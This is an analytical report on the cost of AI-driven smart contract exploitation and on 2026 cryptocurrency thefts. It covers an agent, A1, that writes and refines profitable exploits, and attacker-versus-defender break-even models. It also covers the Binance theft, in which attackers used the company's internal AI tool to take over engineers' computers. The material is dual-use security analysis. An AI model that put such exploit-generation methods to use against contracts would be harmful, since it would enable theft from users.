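Gervais and Zhou (2025) built an AI agent called A1 that writes an exploit for a smart contract, runs it on a copy of the blockchain and uses any errors to improve it. A1 reports a flaw only if the exploit makes a profit. Their paper, *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, examines who can afford to scan contracts this way.

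A1 was tested on 36 past thefts, with six models run twice on each. At least one run succeeded in 26 of the 36 cases, and the best results added up to $9.33 million. As with SCONE-bench, the total is lopsided, with one contract accounting for $8.59 million, again 92%. The 432 runs cost about $335 in total.

Gervais and Zhou then imagined an attacker and a defender who both use A1 and are equally likely to find a flaw first. The attacker takes everything that the exploit can yield. The defender reports the flaw and receives a bounty, a reward from the project, which they assumed to be 10% of that amount. If V is the value of the exploit, ρ the share of contracts that are vulnerable, b the bounty as a share of V, and c the cost of a scan, the expected profit per scan is:

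attacker: ρV/2 − c

defender: ρbV/2 − c

The attacker therefore breaks even when V = 2c/ρ, and the defender when V = 2c/(bρ). With c at $3, the results are:

| Share of contracts that are vulnerable | Attacker breaks even at | Defender breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| 0.01% | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| 0.001% | $600,000 | $6 million |

A defender's bounty is a tenth of what an attacker could steal, so the defender needs exploits worth ten times as much to cover the same scanning costs. The gap grows if both sides reinvest. An attacker who steals $100,000 can pay for about 33,000 more scans, while a defender with a $10,000 bounty can pay for only 3,300.

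The median theft in CyberChainBench earned the thief about $49,000. If one contract in a thousand is vulnerable, searching for flaws of that size is profitable for someone who intends to steal the money, but not for someone who intends to report the flaws.

The exact thresholds are less certain than the ratio between them. Gervais and Zhou wrote that 95% of runs with their best model, o3-pro, cost less than $3, yet they reported an average of $3.59 for the same model. Using the average raises the thresholds at 0.1% to about $7,200 and $72,000. The formulas also assume that one of the two always finds the flaw, although o3-pro succeeded in only 54% of its runs on contracts known to be vulnerable. An attacker also may not keep the full value, since stolen money is hard to launder and some of it may be frozen.

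The result was similar in the 2,849-contract experiment. Scanning cost $3,476, and with a 10% bounty, the two flaws would have earned an honest researcher about $370. Even that assumes somebody would have paid, but one developer didn't reply to the researchers, and they found no way to contact the other.

### Developers can scan first

The tenfold gap applies to outsiders who hunt for bounties. A developer who scans a contract before launch is in a much better position, because there is only one contract to scan, an attacker usually can't see the code yet, and a flaw can be fixed by editing a file. The developer also gains the full value of the loss avoided, rather than a tenth of it. Gervais and Zhou suggested offering A1 directly to project owners for this purpose, and Xiao and colleagues designed their software so developers could use it before launch.

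Most of a developer's cost comes from checking the results. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) divides the cost of defensive work into finding possible flaws, confirming them, working out how much damage they could do, preparing a fix, and reviewing and releasing it. A cheap scanner that produces many false alarms saves money on the first task but adds to the cost of the others.

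A developer's break-even point can be written as:

L = (c + h) / (p × r)

Scanning a contract pays off when p × r × L > c + h, where L is the loss that a serious flaw would cause, c is the price of the scan, h is the cost of checking its findings, p is the chance that the contract has a serious flaw, and r is the chance that the scan finds it. Suppose a scan costs $3, checking its findings takes $500 of an expert's time, and the scan catches half of all serious flaws. If 10% of new contracts have a serious flaw, scanning pays off when the flaw would cause a loss of more than about $10,000. If only 0.1% do, the threshold rises to about $1 million.

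The first case is more realistic for a new, unaudited DeFi project, since such code often has several serious flaws. An agent like A1 can also reduce h to almost zero because it reports only exploits that work. However, it would miss flaws that lock up users' money without making an attacker richer.

Searching a smart contract for flaws with AI costs far less than an ordinary audit. Hu and colleagues put a human audit of a medium-sized DeFi project at $70,000 to $150,000 or more. Their own AI tool costs $2.31 per 10,000 lines of code. It found 79% of the known flaws in 30 audit contests, and about 47% of its reports were wrong. Their summary gives a detection rate of 92% alongside the same price, but that rate comes from a version without the final check for false alarms, and 77% of that version's reports were wrong.

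Developers can easily afford to scan their contracts, but some have little reason to. If a contract fails, its users usually lose the money, and an anonymous developer who launched a token in an afternoon may not care. A clean scan also becomes less reassuring over time. A year after launch, an attacker can use a better model than the developer had, and by then the code may be impossible to change.

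Developers can also make attacks more expensive by spreading a contract's code across several addresses. The Hong Kong team's method for doing this barely changed the price of a scan with GPT-5.5, but it reduced correct answers from 96 to 12. By Huang and colleagues' figures, the cost of each correct answer rose from about 44 cents to $4.12. When the researchers told the model how the method worked, it got 32 right, so the method would be less effective against an attacker who knows about it.

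## How was cryptocurrency actually stolen in 2026?

Thieves took most of the money in 2026 by getting into companies' systems, often after deceiving an employee. Flaws in smart contracts led to more thefts but much smaller losses. The clearest case of AI use in a large theft is the October attack on Binance, in which attackers took over an AI tool belonging to the exchange.

### The trend in DeFi losses

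Binance Research, citing data from the tracker DefiLlama, reported that annual DeFi losses fell steadily from $3.6 billion in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025. It said losses then jumped, reaching $621 million in April 2026 alone, the worst month since March 2022.

The figure for 2020 is probably wrong. Fortune's *5 biggest crypto hacks 2022* (2022) called 2022 a record year, with over $3 billion stolen across all of cryptocurrency. According to crypto.news' *DefiLlama*, the tracker's total for all thefts from 2016 to May 2024 was $7.7 billion. If 2020 and 2022 accounted for $6.6 billion of that, only $1.1 billion would be left for the other years. Fortune also put DeFi losses in October 2022 at $718 million, more than in April 2026.

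The decline after 2022 has better support. CryptoSlate's *DeFi’s old hack vectors are fading* reports that the median loss per theft fell from $6 million in 2022 to $1.5 million in 2025. Attacks on bridges, which move coins between blockchains, cost $1.9 billion in 2022.

That decline seems to have ended in 2026. DefiLlama (2026) put cumulative DeFi losses at $9.345 billion on 28 November, $227 million more than in late August. Adding April's losses brings the total for those roughly four months to $848 million. Losses in 2026 would exceed those in 2025 if the other seven months averaged just over $22 million each. November's DeFi losses were about $59 million, less than a tenth of April's.

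DefiLlama counted $8.84 billion in cryptocurrency losses from 372 incidents by 28 November, or $2.48 billion without the theft from Binance. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026) used DefiLlama's data to compare the first ten months of 2026 with the same period in 2025. Excluding the Binance theft, losses fell by about 5%, although the number of incidents rose from 120 to 325.

Trackers disagree about which thefts to count. The security firm PeckShield estimated November's losses at $268.8 million, according to Coin Insider's *PeckShield Reports $268.8M in November Crypto Hack Losses*, while DefiLlama's entries for the month add up to about $101 million. About half of PeckShield's total is a theft from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa. The thieves transferred ordinary money out of the bank's own account and may have converted it into cryptocurrency afterwards, so it is debatable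 whether this was a cryptocurrency theft.

### Stolen access or flawed code

Binance Research traced 66% of "these exploits" to compromised access controls, such as stolen keys and passwords. It didn't say whether that was a share of the thefts or of the money stolen.

The figure can't be the share of April's DeFi losses caused by access-control failures. The Drift and Kelp DAO thefts made up about 95% of that month's DeFi losses, in nearly equal parts. The share would therefore be at least 95% if access-control failures caused both thefts, and at most 53% if they caused only one.

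The share of thefts is also an unlikely explanation. DefiLlama recorded 99 thefts in the second quarter, more than in any earlier quarter, and flaws in protocol logic were by far the most common type. The security firm Hacken attributed 71 of the third quarter's 107 incidents (also 66%) to smart contracts, the opposite cause, according to iProUP's *El mercado cripto sufrió más de 100 ataques en 3 meses* (2026).

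Binance was right about how most of the money is stolen. МирТесен's *Hacken* (2026), a short Russian item, reports that compromised keys and infrastructure caused 88.3% of the roughly $764 million stolen in the second quarter. In the third quarter, smart contract flaws accounted for $228 million of the $1.18 billion lost, or 19%. Hacken attributed another 77% to outside suppliers, development tools and security fixes not installed in time.

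DefiLlama's labels make code look more important than it was. In November, 17 of its entries carried the label "protocol logic", but 11 of those gave the technique as unknown. One was the theft of more than $40 million from Mercado Bitcoin, a Brazilian exchange, where attackers had got into a company system. Sorting the entries for 1 to 27 November by DefiLlama's descriptions instead of its labels gives this breakdown:

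| Cause | Losses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys or accounts, or breached infrastructure | $40.8 million | 41% |
| Mercado Bitcoin, exact cause unknown | $40 million | 40% |
| Identified flaw in a contract or protocol | $11.4 million | 11% |
| Other or unclear | $8.4 million | 8% |

The largest loss from an identified code flaw was $3.7 million at Kava Lend. An arithmetic error made an interest index grow about 243,000-fold, which let the attackers borrow with almost no real collateral. An AI auditor might well have caught this error, but it would not have helped Wagyu, which lost $13.5 million after an attacker reportedly found a signing key in files that a hosting company had kept after a server was deleted.

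### The largest thefts before Binance

| Victim | Date | Loss | Main cause | Evidence that thieves used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 1 April | $295 million | Deceived staff | Speculation by analysts |
| Kelp DAO | 18 April | $293 million | Weak infrastructure | None known |
| Liquid Network | 6 September | $320 million | Flawed code | Speculation based on timing |
| Bitget | 24 September | $387 million | Flaw in an outside security product | None known |
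| Tectonic | Third quarter | $120 million | Probably a smart contract flaw | None known |
| Coldcard | Third quarter | $115 million | Flawed firmware | None known |

Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026) reports that neither the theft from Drift, a DeFi trading platform, nor the theft from Kelp DAO exploited a smart contract. It describes the largest recent thefts as long deceptions in which attackers try to get into the computers of people with special access.

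The theft from Drift involved weeks of targeted manipulation, according to BeInCrypto. Analysts at TRM Labs had begun to speculate that North Korean hackers were using AI to research targets and deceive people. That would help explain why the attack was more elaborate than North Korea's usual thefts of private keys. This is plausible, but a patient and well-funded group could have done the same without AI.

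Attackers stole Kelp DAO's money by exploiting a bridge, according to CoinMarketCap's *DeFi Losses Pass $600M in Three Weeks With Kelp DAO Bridge Exploit* (2026). In *Crypto Security Concerns Rise Following Major DeFi Hack*, Miller (2026) blames weaknesses in Kelp DAO's infrastructure and identifies the attackers as the Lazarus Group, which has ties to North Korea.

The biggest theft of the year that clearly came from flawed code was from Liquid, though the code wasn't a smart contract. Liquid is a blockchain separate from Bitcoin's, where people trade L-BTC, a token that the network promises to exchange for real bitcoins from a shared reserve. Crypto Valley Journal's *Adam Back's Blockstream fights for USD 50 million after Liquid hack* (2026) explains that the attackers used a bug in Liquid's software to create L-BTC with no bitcoins behind them. They exchanged these for about 4,000 of the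 roughly 4,200 bitcoins in the reserve. They didn't need to steal any keys, because the network's own key holders signed the withdrawal as if it were valid.

A developer at Blockstream, the company behind Liquid, wrote a fix for the bug on 3 August, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Liquid Network-Hack* (2026), but the version in use a month later didn't include it. Better detection would therefore have changed little unless it had also led Blockstream to release the fix sooner.

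Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream’s Liquid Network* reports that some people blamed AI for the theft because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. OpenAI rated it as its first model able to find unknown flaws and exploit them unaided. The timing is weak evidence, because the August fix, if it was public, could have led attackers to the bug with or without a new model.

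AI may have played a part on the defenders' side. A group called Bitcoin Red Team says it warned Blockstream about the flaw. Blockstream denies ignoring the warnings and blames a flawed "AI-related bug fix", according to Whale Alert's *Bitcoin Red Team Says Blockstream Was Warned Before Liquid Exploit* (2026). The phrase could mean that AI wrote the fix or found the bug. The attackers, who called themselves security researchers, returned about 85% of the bitcoins and kept the rest as a reward, which Blockstream calls theft.

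The other three thefts involved different kinds of flaw. A security product from another company let attackers transfer funds out of internet-connected wallets at Bitget, a centralised exchange. An error dating from 2021 made it possible to reconstruct some of the private keys stored on Coldcard devices. Hacken's totals only add up if it counted the theft from Tectonic, a lending protocol, as a smart contract flaw. The operators of Tectonic's blockchain reversed most of that loss, about $111 million, by erasing 114 minutes of transactions.

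### Is AI behind the increase in small thefts?

The number of incidents nearly tripled while losses outside Binance fell slightly. That is roughly what we would expect if AI had made it possible to search small contracts for flaws with little effort. In the third quarter, 98 of the 107 incidents Hacken counted cost less than $10 million each, and the median loss was $670,000.

But AI also helps researchers notice thefts. Protos points out that the near-constant reports of incidents could reflect more attacks or just better detection, since the same tools can pick out suspicious transactions in blockchain data. DefiLlama's list for November includes a theft of only $2,260. A fairer comparison would count only thefts above $1 million, which researchers were less likely to miss in 2025.

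AI use is also hard to confirm in any single contract theft. The blockchain records an attacker's transactions but not whether a person or a model wrote the code that made them. To find out, investigators would usually need the attacker's computer or an AI company's records. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that thieves aren't using AI.

### The October theft from Binance

Thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance on 29 October, and two days later the FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). North Korea denied involvement. President Trump also expressed doubt, according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026).

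The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's account. In June, an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded software the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets. In September, they interviewed another employee for a fake job and set a coding assignment that contained malware.

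On 20 October, the attackers used that employee's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two other engineers' computers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script that got Binance's systems to authorise the transfers. The first 233 million XRP coins left within four minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interview and Malicious Ad* (2026).

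According to Binance, AI played a part, but the AI tool was Binance's own. The tool may have mattered mainly because it gave access to other computers, which an ordinary administration tool could also do.

The day after the theft, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported an expert's warning that the theft signalled a wave of AI hacking. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, saw no evidence that AI agents had directly carried out the attack, but inferred from its speed that the thieves were using AI to improve their methods. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, since an ordinary script can also move coins within minutes.

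### Why the prevented-loss figure misses the theft

Binance's $10.53 billion figure concerns fraud against users, so the theft is consistent with it. The attackers deceived Binance's employees and went through the company's wallet systems rather than customers' accounts.

The $10.5 billion figure couldn't have reflected the theft either, because it adds up the money Binance says it kept from criminals without subtracting what they took. The thieves took more in one night than the $4.6 billion Binance says it prevented in the first half of 2026, yet Binance's next total could still be higher.

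Binance also reported stopping 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026 and said it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen money. Neither the attacks nor the money belongs in a total of prevented user fraud. If Binance included the frozen money in a later figure, the total would jump for a reason unrelated to scams.

The April report's statement that no major attack on a centralised exchange had succeeded so far in 2026 covered only four months. Such thefts are rare and very large, so a few months without one is weak evidence of safety. Bitget lost $387 million in September, and the theft from Binance followed five weeks later. By DefiLlama's count, the two thefts account for 76% of everything stolen in 2026.

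Binance has since expanded its use of AI to look for unusual behaviour inside its systems, according to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*. This kind of monitoring might have had a better chance of stopping the October attack than a scam filter or a smart contract auditor. The company's existing security software had failed to recognise the malware from the fake interview.

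### How much could better code checks have saved?

Better detection of smart contract flaws could have prevented at most about 5% of the year's losses. Hacken's figures imply that such flaws accounted for at most $317 million of the $1.94 billion stolen in the second and third quarters, or 16%. Applying that share to the $2.48 billion stolen outside Binance during the year gives about $400 million.

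This estimate is rough, because it combines two trackers and assumes that the other months were similar. It also depends on which flaws count:

| Flaws included | Losses | Share without Binance | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contracts only | about $0.40 billion | 16% | 5% |
| Also Liquid and Coldcard | about $0.84 billion | 34% | 9% |
| Also Bitget | about $1.23 billion | 50% | 14% |

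The wider totals overstate how much detection could have prevented, since Blockstream already had a fix for Liquid's bug and Bitget's flaw was in another company's product. Even preventing 5% of the losses would have required developers to find every smart contract flaw before a thief did and repair it. Finding and repairing two thirds of the flaws, about the share that GPT-5.5 detected on EVMbench, would have prevented about 3% of the losses.
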